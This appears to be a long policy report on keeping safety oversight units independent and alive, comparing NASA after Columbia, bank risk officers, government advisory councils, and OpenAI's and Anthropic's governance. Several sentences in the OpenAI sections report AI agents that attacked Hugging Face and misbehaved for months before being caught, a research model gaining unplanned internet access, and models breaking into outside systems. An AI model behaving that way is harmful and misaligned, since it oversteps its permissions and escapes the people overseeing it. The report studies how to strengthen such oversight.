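NASA had heard similar criticism before. For 36 years, its safety offices had been formally independent but mostly not in practice. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but did not give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on programmes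 and field centres for money. Congress's audit agency recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the area where foam had hit the shuttle. Managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. They estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Boeing had recently moved responsibility for the model from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The programme had predicted that this move would increase the risk to missions. An AI company that moves people between teams in one building should lose less expertise, unless its most experienced people resign, as several did at OpenAI.

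The safety staff's lack of independence was only one cause of the accident. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. Even an independent office might have missed the danger if it had too few engineers.

### An independent authority made of engineers

"The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. The board proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could waive them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

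One of the board's models was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had operated for over 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety there, not a separate group of inspectors. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. The proposal therefore drew on both sides of the argument, since the people judging safety would be engineers who understood the design, but the programme could not cut their budget or overrule them.

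The evidence that such arrangements prevent accidents is weaker than the Navy's record suggests, because the board chose its three models for their success. Another of the three was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets before Air Force launches. Those launches had a 2.9% chance of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, but the two groups may have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads as well as their checks.

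Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, called the independent authority one of the board's most difficult recommendations. According to SpaceNews, he appointed Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help establish and lead it. NASA then gave individual senior engineers "warrants", which made their authority equal to a programme manager's on questions of human safety. In 2006 the next administrator, Michael Griffin, began to replace the warrants and return the authority to the engineering departments at the field centres.

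| Arrangement | Who paid the reviewers | Who could waive a technical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle programme before the accident | Mostly the programmes | The shuttle programme |
| The board's proposal, 2003 | NASA headquarters | The independent authority alone |
| Warrants, until 2006 | A headquarters pool | The engineers who held the warrants |
| Griffin's system, from 2006 | Field centres, separately from the programmes | Designated engineering, safety and medical officials |

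Griffin dispersed the authority but kept it outside the programmes' chain of command. He argued in *The Role of Governance* that if the two chains were not separate, either the schedule or technical perfection would always win. His example was a 2006 shuttle launch. The programme's managers decided to fly, but officials outside the programme were worried about foam again and appealed, and the dispute reached him. He approved the launch and the crew came home safely, though the objection may still have been right. The appeal shows that an objection could reach the top.

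NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents this system as carrying out the board's recommendation, which is only partly true. The authority now runs through the directors of the field centres, who must also deliver programme work. But it does control waivers, and NASA describes its funding as separate from the programmes'.

The system's limits showed in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule briefly lost control on its way to the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. NASA (2026) later classed the flight as its most serious type of mishap. Jared Isaacman, the administrator by then, said that NASA had let its wish for a second company able to carry crews "influence engineering and operational decisions", according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. The reforms after Columbia were meant mainly to keep technical judgements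 free of that kind of pressure. Still, NASA made the cautious choice to bring the astronauts home on a different spacecraft.

NASA also kept a central team, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, set up after the Columbia accident to give programmes quick access to experts and to do its own tests. The centre was still testing high-risk projects in the 2025 financial year, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*, so it has lasted longer than many of the units described earlier. One likely reason is that programmes can ask it to solve problems as well as hear its criticism, which gives it supporters inside the agency. Its future is not guaranteed. NASA's outside safety panel has warned that staff losses and uncertain budgets could weaken the agency's oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

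### Risk officers at American banks

NASA is a single agency with too few fatal accidents to compare different structures statistically. Banks allow a broader comparison because there are many of them and their share prices give a daily measure of risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

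For each company and year, Ellul and Yerramilli built a risk management index from six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

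They combined these into one number with principal component analysis, which weights each measure by how closely it moves with the others. They measured tail risk, the risk of large losses, as the average fall in the company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

From 1995 to 2010, companies that scored higher on the index one year had lower tail risk the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with 5.4% lower tail risk in comparisons between companies, and 13.2% lower in comparisons of each company with itself over time. The average fall on the worst days was 4.7%, so these estimates imply falls of about 4.4% and 4.1% instead. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns. The differences in tail risk are modest, but they can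 be worth a lot of money to a large bank on the worst days.

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also promote its risk officer, even if the officer makes no difference. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in caution, but not for a bank that becomes more cautious and changes both at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore tried to isolate the part of each bank's index that came from outside pressure, using how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The result held, but banks of similar size may share other things that affect risk, such as regulation and lines of business. A further test used banks' own histories to account for the effect of past risk on the index. The check on that method returned a p-value of 1, which often means that a model has too many variables for the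 check to detect a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli concede that a bank's underlying caution and its risk management probably both matter, and that their effects are hard to separate.

The study also gives little guidance on which protection to copy. In its comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight was clearly linked to tail risk on its own. The index doesn't record where risk analysts sit or whom the risk officer reports to, so a bank could score highly with its analysts spread across the trading floor. If the findings carry over to AI companies, they suggest that the seniority of the head of safety and the board's attention matter, but they don't show whether safety staff need their own team.

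In *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied a 2018 law that relaxed federal oversight of some large banks, a change the banks did not individually choose. Those banks then became riskier and more profitable, and spent less on compliance. This evidence is about regulators, not internal risk officers, but it shows why managers may want less checking even when the checks work.

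### What OpenAI's pauses show

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up Preparedness at the end of July 2026. The company still slowed or stopped work several times after that. In early August it slowed its next model, whose hacking abilities had reached what the company considered a critical threshold, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In late September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had fallen short in safety tests.

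These decisions are good evidence that people at OpenAI could still stop work after the reorganisation. Shelving Astra is the strongest example, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and its leaders gave up a planned launch while preparing to list on the stock market. But the stops were short. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause. It released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

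The pauses can't show that dispersal works as well as a separate team. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, so the same people might have made it under the old structure. It is also unclear how many other problems safety staff raised without getting a delay, because outsiders usually don't see the warnings that OpenAI overrules.

The old structure's record was not good either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been misbehaving for months before anyone caught them, and according to the Financial Times, Preparedness still existed then. But OpenAI may already have dispersed much of the team's work by 2025, so outsiders can't be sure whether the break-in is evidence against the old structure or the new one.

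Public attention may explain the pauses better than organisational structure does. PBS reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations while adding monitoring, after disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA to be very careful just after the accident but warned that this energy would "inevitably dissipate over time", so it wanted structural changes. Evidence from banking also casts doubt on whether organisations learn from crises. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards.

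A more informative test would be whether OpenAI accepts a costly delay in a year when no scandal is pushing it to act. OpenAI could provide better evidence sooner by publishing how often its safety staff ask for a delay and how often its leaders agree.

### Robinson's case for nuclear-style checks

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and argued that this approach was becoming too dangerous as AI grew more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care.

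Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by planning slowly and carefully and having several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to do this, "but other people do."

Layered safety checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three checks and each misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 1 dangerous model in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose deadline pressure makes all three checks useless for 1 launch in 20. The chance of missing a dangerous model rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times higher. Three checks run under the same hurried executive may therefore give much less protection than three independent ones, which is a good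 reason to put at least one under someone else.

Nuclear-style planning is harder to do for AI. Engineers understand reactors well enough to plan for most failures, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. This also strengthens the case for going slowly. More layers of protection are not always better. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that backup systems add complexity, which can itself cause failures.

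OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That promise comes closest to answering Robinson, but the company did not say who would judge what it could safely manage, or whether that person would also be responsible for the next launch.

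## Which legal protections have kept government units alive?

NASA gave its senior engineers independent authority after the Columbia accident, then rearranged that authority three years later without needing outside approval. A legislature can make a unit harder to undo by creating it in statute, protecting its head from dismissal, guaranteeing its funding, making it answer to more than one body or official, or giving it a task that other people's procedures depend on. Each of these protections has worked for some units and failed for others. Most of the failures came where one party or official controlled every step needed to bypass the protection.

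### Two Canadian councils and a Dutch one

Canada's Parliament created the Economic Council in 1963 and the Science Council in 1966. The Economic Council studied the economy's medium- and long-term prospects and reported directly to the prime minister, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Economic Council of Canada*. It had about 60 economists in 1983. The Science Council advised on science and technology from outside the ministries and published its reports as it delivered them. Both councils could only give advice, and they depended on federal money.

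In February 1992 the government announced that it would eliminate, defer, merge or privatise 46 organisations (Mazankowski, 1992, *The Budget Speech*). Both councils were on the budget's list of bodies to eliminate, which Dufour and Kinder quote in *Canada requires a new, effective and inclusive science advisory architecture*. Dufour and Kinder put the total saving at $22 million, at most about 2% of the $1 billion that the government planned to cut from the next year's spending.

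The government closed the Science Council in June 1992, while it still had a legal basis. The act dissolving the councils became law about eight months later, on 4 February 1993. The governing Conservatives had a majority in the House of Commons, so the people who wanted the councils gone could also repeal their statutes.

*Canadian Science Policy and the Retreat from Transformative Politics* (Clowater, 2012) reports that many Canadians believed the government was silencing its critics. The Science Council had certainly been a critic. It wanted the state to build up Canadian technology companies and thought Canadian industry was too weak for the free trade the government was pursuing with the United States. But the government closed the Science Council in the same budget as the Economic Council, which had argued for freer trade.

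In October 1991 the Economic Council published a low estimate of what Quebec's separation would cost the economy, while the government was trying to hold the country together. It had also clashed for years with the finance department, which ran the cuts. Each council had annoyed someone powerful, but the list covered 46 organisations, some of them only merged or sold, and is too broad to be explained by revenge alone.

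The government's explanation was that money was short and private institutes now did similar economic research. There were more of these institutes than in 1963, but few could keep a large team on one question for two or three years, as the Economic Council had.

The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy has survived since 1972, when the government set it up provisionally. Parliament gave it a statute in 1976. Its members, mostly professors, serve five-year terms and advise on long-term questions that involve several ministries. The prime minister's ministry houses and funds the council, but the council chooses its own subjects after consulting the prime minister and publishes its findings.

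In 1996 the Dutch parliament passed a law, nicknamed the Desert Act, that abolished most of the country's permanent advisory bodies to make way for a smaller system. The Scientific Council survived, but its statute can't be the whole reason, because many of the abolished bodies had one too. The reformers mainly wanted to remove the many bodies attached to single ministries, which often had seats for interest groups, and the Scientific Council was not one of these.

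### What happens when a fixed term ends

A fixed term lets the head of a unit plan beyond the next election. It usually comes with removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes or with another body's consent.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, whom the Speaker then appointed (World Future Council, 2016). The committee chose Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. He could examine any bill, demand information, attach an opinion to a bill and initiate bills of his own.

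The commissioner also had a right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay a bill. He rarely used this right, and then only behind the scenes, because it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", as quoted in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). Some legislators resented the commission anyway. A Knesset researcher, Teschner, attributed its end to its cost and to members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it told them what was good and bad instead of giving them facts and a range of views.

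It was reasonable for an elected politician to make that complaint about an unelected official. But Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment even though it had kept almost entirely to presenting facts and options.

Shoham served his full five years. In 2006 the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later repealed the commission's legal basis. The fixed term had protected the commissioner while it lasted, but once it ended, opponents could stop the commission's work by leaving the post vacant. A rule keeping the outgoing head in office until a successor takes over would have made this harder. American law has such a rule for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

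Hungary's ombudsman for future generations lost his post two years before his term was due to end. Parliament had elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in 2008 for six years, by a two-thirds majority. He had about 35 staff, investigated complaints about environmental harm, and could seek to suspend official decisions that threatened serious damage. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution on its own. That constitution merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office from January 2012, and Fülöp became a deputy to the new ombudsman.

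The government presented the replacement of four ombudsmen with one as a simplification, and a single ombudsman is easier for the public to find. But the deputy for future generations lost much of the post's power to act alone and could mostly only propose action to the ombudsman. Fülöp resigned in 2012, and the deputy's post still exists.

The same reform also cut short the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner. EU law required that official to be independent, and in April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken that law. The ruling came more than two years too late to save the old office. Fülöp had no similar claim, because no EU law required an ombudsman for future generations. An outside court can rule against a government that breaks a promise of independence, but the ruling may come too late to keep a unit running.

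Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner through a 2015 act. The commissioner serves seven years and reviews whether public bodies are considering the long-term effects of their decisions. These bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but may reject them with good reason. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that was expected to cost well over £1 billion. The first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental harm, so it is unclear how much Howe's opposition affected the decision.

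Howe's office cost very roughly £1.5 million a year, and some Welsh Conservatives thought even that was a waste. She completed her term in 2023, and the Welsh government appointed Derek Walker to succeed her, a step Israel never took. But Labour led the Welsh government throughout the office's first decade, so those years provide little evidence of whether the law would protect it from a hostile government.

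### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, limits on the president's power to fire board and commission members rested largely on a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let a president dismiss members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court upheld that limit because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Dozens of other boards have similar protection in their statutes.

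In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes for removal listed in the statute, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

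Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president. In his view, officials who carry out the law use that power on the president's behalf, and voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can dismiss them. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The majority held that all three are uses of executive power, so Congress could not limit the president's right to fire the commissioners.

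Three justices dissented and pointed out that the Constitution has no provision specifically on removal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The ruling lets a new president remove all five FTC members on the first day. Before it, a new president would have had to work for a while with a commission that predecessors had mostly chosen. Members have seven-year terms, so if they all served full terms and the terms were evenly spread, a president would fill about three of the five seats (5 × 4/7) in four years.

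The decision does not abolish any agency. In earlier cases the Court struck down only the unlawful removal rule and left the rest of the statute in force, a practice Roberts defended. The direct danger to a protected agency is therefore that it will have a compliant head or no head at all.

Several protections are still standing:

- Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work.
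- A body that exercises no executive power may still have protected members, though the Court did not define where executive power begins.
- Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history.
- The Court left open the position of judges on special courts, such as the Tax Court.

The Court decided the Federal Reserve question separately on the same day. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers" from being fired. These officers work under a department head and include many of the people who might run a small safety office.

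Most of the American units described earlier had no removal protection, so the ruling matters more for the design of new units. It forces a choice between enforcement power and independence from the president. If Congress created a safety commission that could fine companies or block a product, the president could fire its members at will. Congress could prevent the president from firing them by placing the commission in the legislative branch, but only if the commission did no more than investigate and report. The Court held in 1986 that a body Congress controls cannot enforce the law.

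Some bodies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, are hard to classify. The board investigates crashes and makes non-binding recommendations, which seems like work Congress might still protect. But it also decides appeals from pilots whose licences the government has suspended, and the Court now treats many such decisions as executive. Trump removed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, a year before the ruling.

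The Congressional Research Service suggests ways for Congress to limit a president's influence without relying on removal protection. Congress could require Senate approval for more posts, set a minimum number of members for a board to act, or require a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party.

These last two rules suit regulators better than units that give warnings. They stop a board from acting without wide agreement, which protects companies from a president who wants to use a regulator against them. But if a president wants a watchdog to keep quiet, its inability to act helps him. In January 2025 Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes. That left one member, too few for the board to start formal investigations or issue reports in its own name.

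### Money outside the yearly budget

A unit that doesn't need a yearly vote for its money avoids the weakness that ended the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1967, Finland's parliament set up Sitra, a fund that pays for research and long-range studies. Sitra has an endowment and is funded mainly by the returns. It answers to parliament but doesn't need money from each budget, so a bad year for public finances doesn't automatically reduce its funding.

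The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how independent funding can fail to protect a unit, although the bureau is a regulator with far more power than a foresight office. Congress let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a fixed limit, instead of asking for a yearly appropriation. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress cut the limit by almost half.

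The law had made money available to the bureau, but the director had to ask for it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire the director at will, so an administration hostile to the bureau could choose who made the request. The two protections depended on each other, and the guaranteed funding protected the bureau much less once the director could be fired at will. An endowment like Sitra's avoids part of this problem because the unit already has the money, though whoever appoints its head can still decide what to spend it on.

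### When two principals help

Answering to two bodies instead of one makes a unit safer if both must agree to close it, but puts it at greater risk if both must agree to keep it going. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each chamber of a legislature has a 10% chance of turning against a unit in a given year, independently of the other. If both chambers must vote for a repeal to close the unit, its yearly risk of closure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both must vote to fund it, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

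Legislative chambers bargain in practice, so neither figure is realistic, but the difference between them helps explain why it was easier to defund the Office of Technology Assessment than to repeal the law that created it.

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, survived the same procedure in 2025. Its head serves a 15-year term, and Congress has never removed one. That year it concluded that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had approved. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee then proposed cutting the agency's budget of about $812 million by roughly half. The Senate did not agree, and the spending law that November kept the budget about the same.

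The Senate held firm, unlike the House in 1995, probably because senators of both parties use the auditors' work. Answering to both chambers gave the agency a second chance, but it still needed the support of at least one of them.

### Estimates that Congress needs

The Congressional Budget Office is the clearest example of protection through a required task. Congress created it in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had approved. Until then, Congress had relied heavily on the president's staff for budget figures. The office opened in 1975. In 2024 it had about 275 staff and a budget of about $70 million, which is roughly three times what the Office of Technology Assessment received in its last full year, before adjusting for inflation.

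Its director has little legal security. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by a simple resolution, though neither has done so.

The Congressional Budget Office is protected by its role in how Congress passes laws. When a committee approves a bill, the office estimates the bill's cost. Budget rules set limits on spending and on the deficit, and a member can object to a bill that breaks them. In the Senate, overriding the objection often takes 60 of the 100 votes. The budget committees have the final say on the figures, but they normally use the office's. Without the office, Congress would need another source that both parties could more or less accept, or it would have to go back to the president's numbers.

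The office survived a direct attack in 2017, after it estimated that a Republican health care bill would leave more than 20 million additional people without insurance. Some conservative members proposed abolishing the division that writes the estimates, which would have eliminated 89 jobs. The House rejected the amendment by 309 votes to 116, although Republicans had the majority and wanted the health bill to pass. Republicans, including some who had attacked the estimates, would still need estimates for their next bill.

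A law that requires a unit to produce an analysis does not oblige anyone to accept the results. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's large tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans instead used a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, under which the bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. Bypassing the office's usual method was much easier for its opponents than closing the office, which kept its staff and budget and published both figures.

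A duty to produce a report protects a unit only if someone else needs the report to do their own work. By law, Canada's Economic Council also had to publish a review of the economy every year, and it published 28. But ministers could pass a budget without reading the review, so nobody else's work was held up when the reviews ended. Israel's commission had a similar weakness, because the Knesset could pass a bill without the commissioner's opinion.

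Finland's Committee for the Future does a small job that others need done. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Parliament could give this job to another committee, so the job alone does not explain why the committee has lasted. Its 17 members are all sitting legislators, and each would lose a committee seat if it closed. It also costs little, because it has a small staff and rarely handles legislation.

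### What units give up for protection

| Body | Main power | Lifespan | Main reason to want it gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Delaying a bill to prepare an opinion | 2001–2006 | Interference with legislators, and cost |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Seeking to suspend official decisions | 2008–2011, then a deputy's post | A single ombudsman, under a new constitution |
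| Economic Council of Canada | Publishing advice | 1963–1992 | Cost, and possibly its estimate for Quebec |
| Science Council of Canada | Publishing advice | 1966–1992 | Cost, and its opposition to free trade |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Recommendations that need a public answer | Since 2016 | Cost |
| Congressional Budget Office | Estimates used in budget rules | Since 1975 | Estimates that hurt particular bills |
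| Dutch Scientific Council | Publishing advice on subjects it chooses | Since 1972 | No serious campaign known |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Drafting parliament's reply to the government | Since 1993 | No serious campaign known |

The two bodies that could delay other people's decisions had the shortest lives. Two cases can't prove a rule, and Hungary's new constitution abolished other ombudsmen too. But it makes sense that politicians would tolerate a body for longer if it criticises decisions than if it delays them.

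The Science Council of Canada is the best example of a unit that gave up access to keep its independence. In 1985 a government review suggested that the science ministry might take over some of the council's functions. Fearing for the council's independence, more than a dozen members marched to the prime minister's office to protest, but they couldn't get a meeting. The government let the council stay independent but cut its $5 million budget in half.

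After that the council could afford few major studies, and it turned to short statements based on workshops and discussion papers. In 1987 the government created a National Advisory Board on Science and Technology, drawn largely from the private sector, to advise the prime minister directly and in private. The council thought the board complemented its own work, since the board handled current issues and the council longer-term ones. Clowater quotes observers who thought the council had "died a natural death" because it lacked influence with the people in power.

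Margaret Thatcher also had a more personal source of advice before she closed her think tank. A leader who can't control an independent adviser may stop listening and find another, and after a few years the independent one really is less useful. Even a law that requires a minister to receive a report can't easily prevent this, because it can't make the minister value the report.

Giving up its independence might not have saved the council either. The council called the science ministry "a junior policy ministry that has never been effective", and within a few years the government had merged the ministry into a larger department for industry. A unit that gives up independence for another body's protection needs to be fairly sure that body will last.

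Other units have given up some candour in exchange for survival. The Congressional Budget Office makes no policy recommendations and spends much of its time on questions that committees choose. It also publishes a 30-year budget outlook, which no committee needs in order to pass a bill. This long-range work survives partly because the same agency does work that Congress can't do without. In Finland, the committee's members belong to the parties whose plans they examine, so it is well placed to get a hearing but less likely to embarrass the government than an outside critic.

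The Dutch council seems to have given up less than most. In 2006, during a bitter national argument about Islam, it published a report arguing that some Islamic political movements could be compatible with democracy. Politicians attacked the report, but the council continued. Its place in the prime minister's ministry gave it some access, and its right to choose its subjects gave it some freedom. Neither would have helped much if a prime minister had been determined to use the budget against it.

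### Did the law or the support come first?

In Finland and the Netherlands, the units had political support before they became permanent. Finland's committee was temporary for seven years before parliament made it permanent in 2000, and the Dutch council worked for about four years before it got its statute. By then, politicians had seen the units' work, and those who disliked it had had a chance to stop it. The laws partly reflected support that already existed, so they explain less of the units' long survival than they appear to.

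The law gave the commissions in Israel and Hungary strong powers before they had any track record. Their founders may have hoped that it would protect the offices while they built up support, but neither had enough time. Canada's councils did have time, almost three decades in one case, but still had too few defenders in 1992. The Science Council's members marched and held a press conference when the government halved the council's budget in 1985, but did neither when it announced the closure seven years later.

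The 2017 vote on the Congressional Budget Office helps to separate the effect of legal protection from that of political support. Opponents attacked the office through a spending bill, the same route that had worked against the Office of Technology Assessment. The 1974 act could not have stopped them, and they did not need to repeal it. They failed because 309 members voted no. Congress had written the office into its procedures four decades earlier, and most of those members had never worked without it, so in that sense the law had created the support that later protected the office.

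A statute can also help in a narrower way, by giving a unit's supporters time. In the United States, a repeal normally needs the approval of both chambers and the president, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A unit with moderate support can survive there for years if its opponents never control enough of the process. In Canada in 1992 and Hungary in 2011, opponents did control the process, and the same kind of law gave much less protection.

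## What can oblige an AI company to keep its safety team?

Federal law requires the Congressional Budget Office to exist, and Congress needs its estimates to pass bills in the usual way. No AI company's safety team has that kind of protection. California, New York and the European Union now regulate the most advanced AI models, but none of their rules requires a developer to employ a separate safety team. The rules mostly cover what a company does and publishes, so a company can often still comply after dissolving the team.

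### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board has the strongest tool for obliging an AI company to keep its safety team. In October 2025 the company, which began as a nonprofit, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

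The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) is a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Employees and members of the public can't enforce it because they aren't parties to it.

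None of the memorandum's 28 terms mentions a safety team. The committee could probably still protect one, because it can require safeguards before a release and could include a properly staffed review team among them. It might also be able to block the company from dispersing a team, but it is unclear whether moving 30 people to other jobs counts as an action "relating to safety and security", because OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words.

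Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its questions had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

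The same report found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they probably depend heavily on OpenAI's own safety staff to tell them what is wrong with a model. If OpenAI dispersed those staff, the committee would keep its veto but might never learn of a reason to use it. This is the easiest way to make the veto ineffective, and the nonprofit would not have to warn the attorney general because the committee's authority would not change.

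Under the California terms, the corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask for its own analysts. But in September 2026 everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so nearly the same people would be making the request and paying for it. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring it would add a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, but after ten months it had not named one.

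Both attorneys general have said they will watch the company, and Delaware's said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain reported soon after the restructuring. But it would be difficult for them to sue over a dispersed team, because they would first have to find a promise that the company broke by dispersing it.

### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic gave some control to outsiders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees don't manage staff, but if the company neglected safety, they could elect different directors, who could replace the chief executive. That might work against years of neglect, but it is far too slow to stop a reorganisation planned for next week.

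Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought in many investors who bought mainly for the return. If that rule survived the listing, the trust's security depends partly on how many votes those investors have.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, is closer to the daily work. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, the officer approved decisions to train or release models, oversaw whether the work had enough resources, and had to tell the board about serious breaches. Having a named person responsible for resources would make it harder to cut a team's resources quietly. But the officer is an employee, only the board can enforce the policy, and a company could keep the officer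 while cutting the team underneath. Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when he took the role in 2024, so he had to balance research against safety, as Mia Glaese now does at OpenAI.

### Reviews that somebody has to write

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further in principle. It argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, each run would have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this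 an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules.

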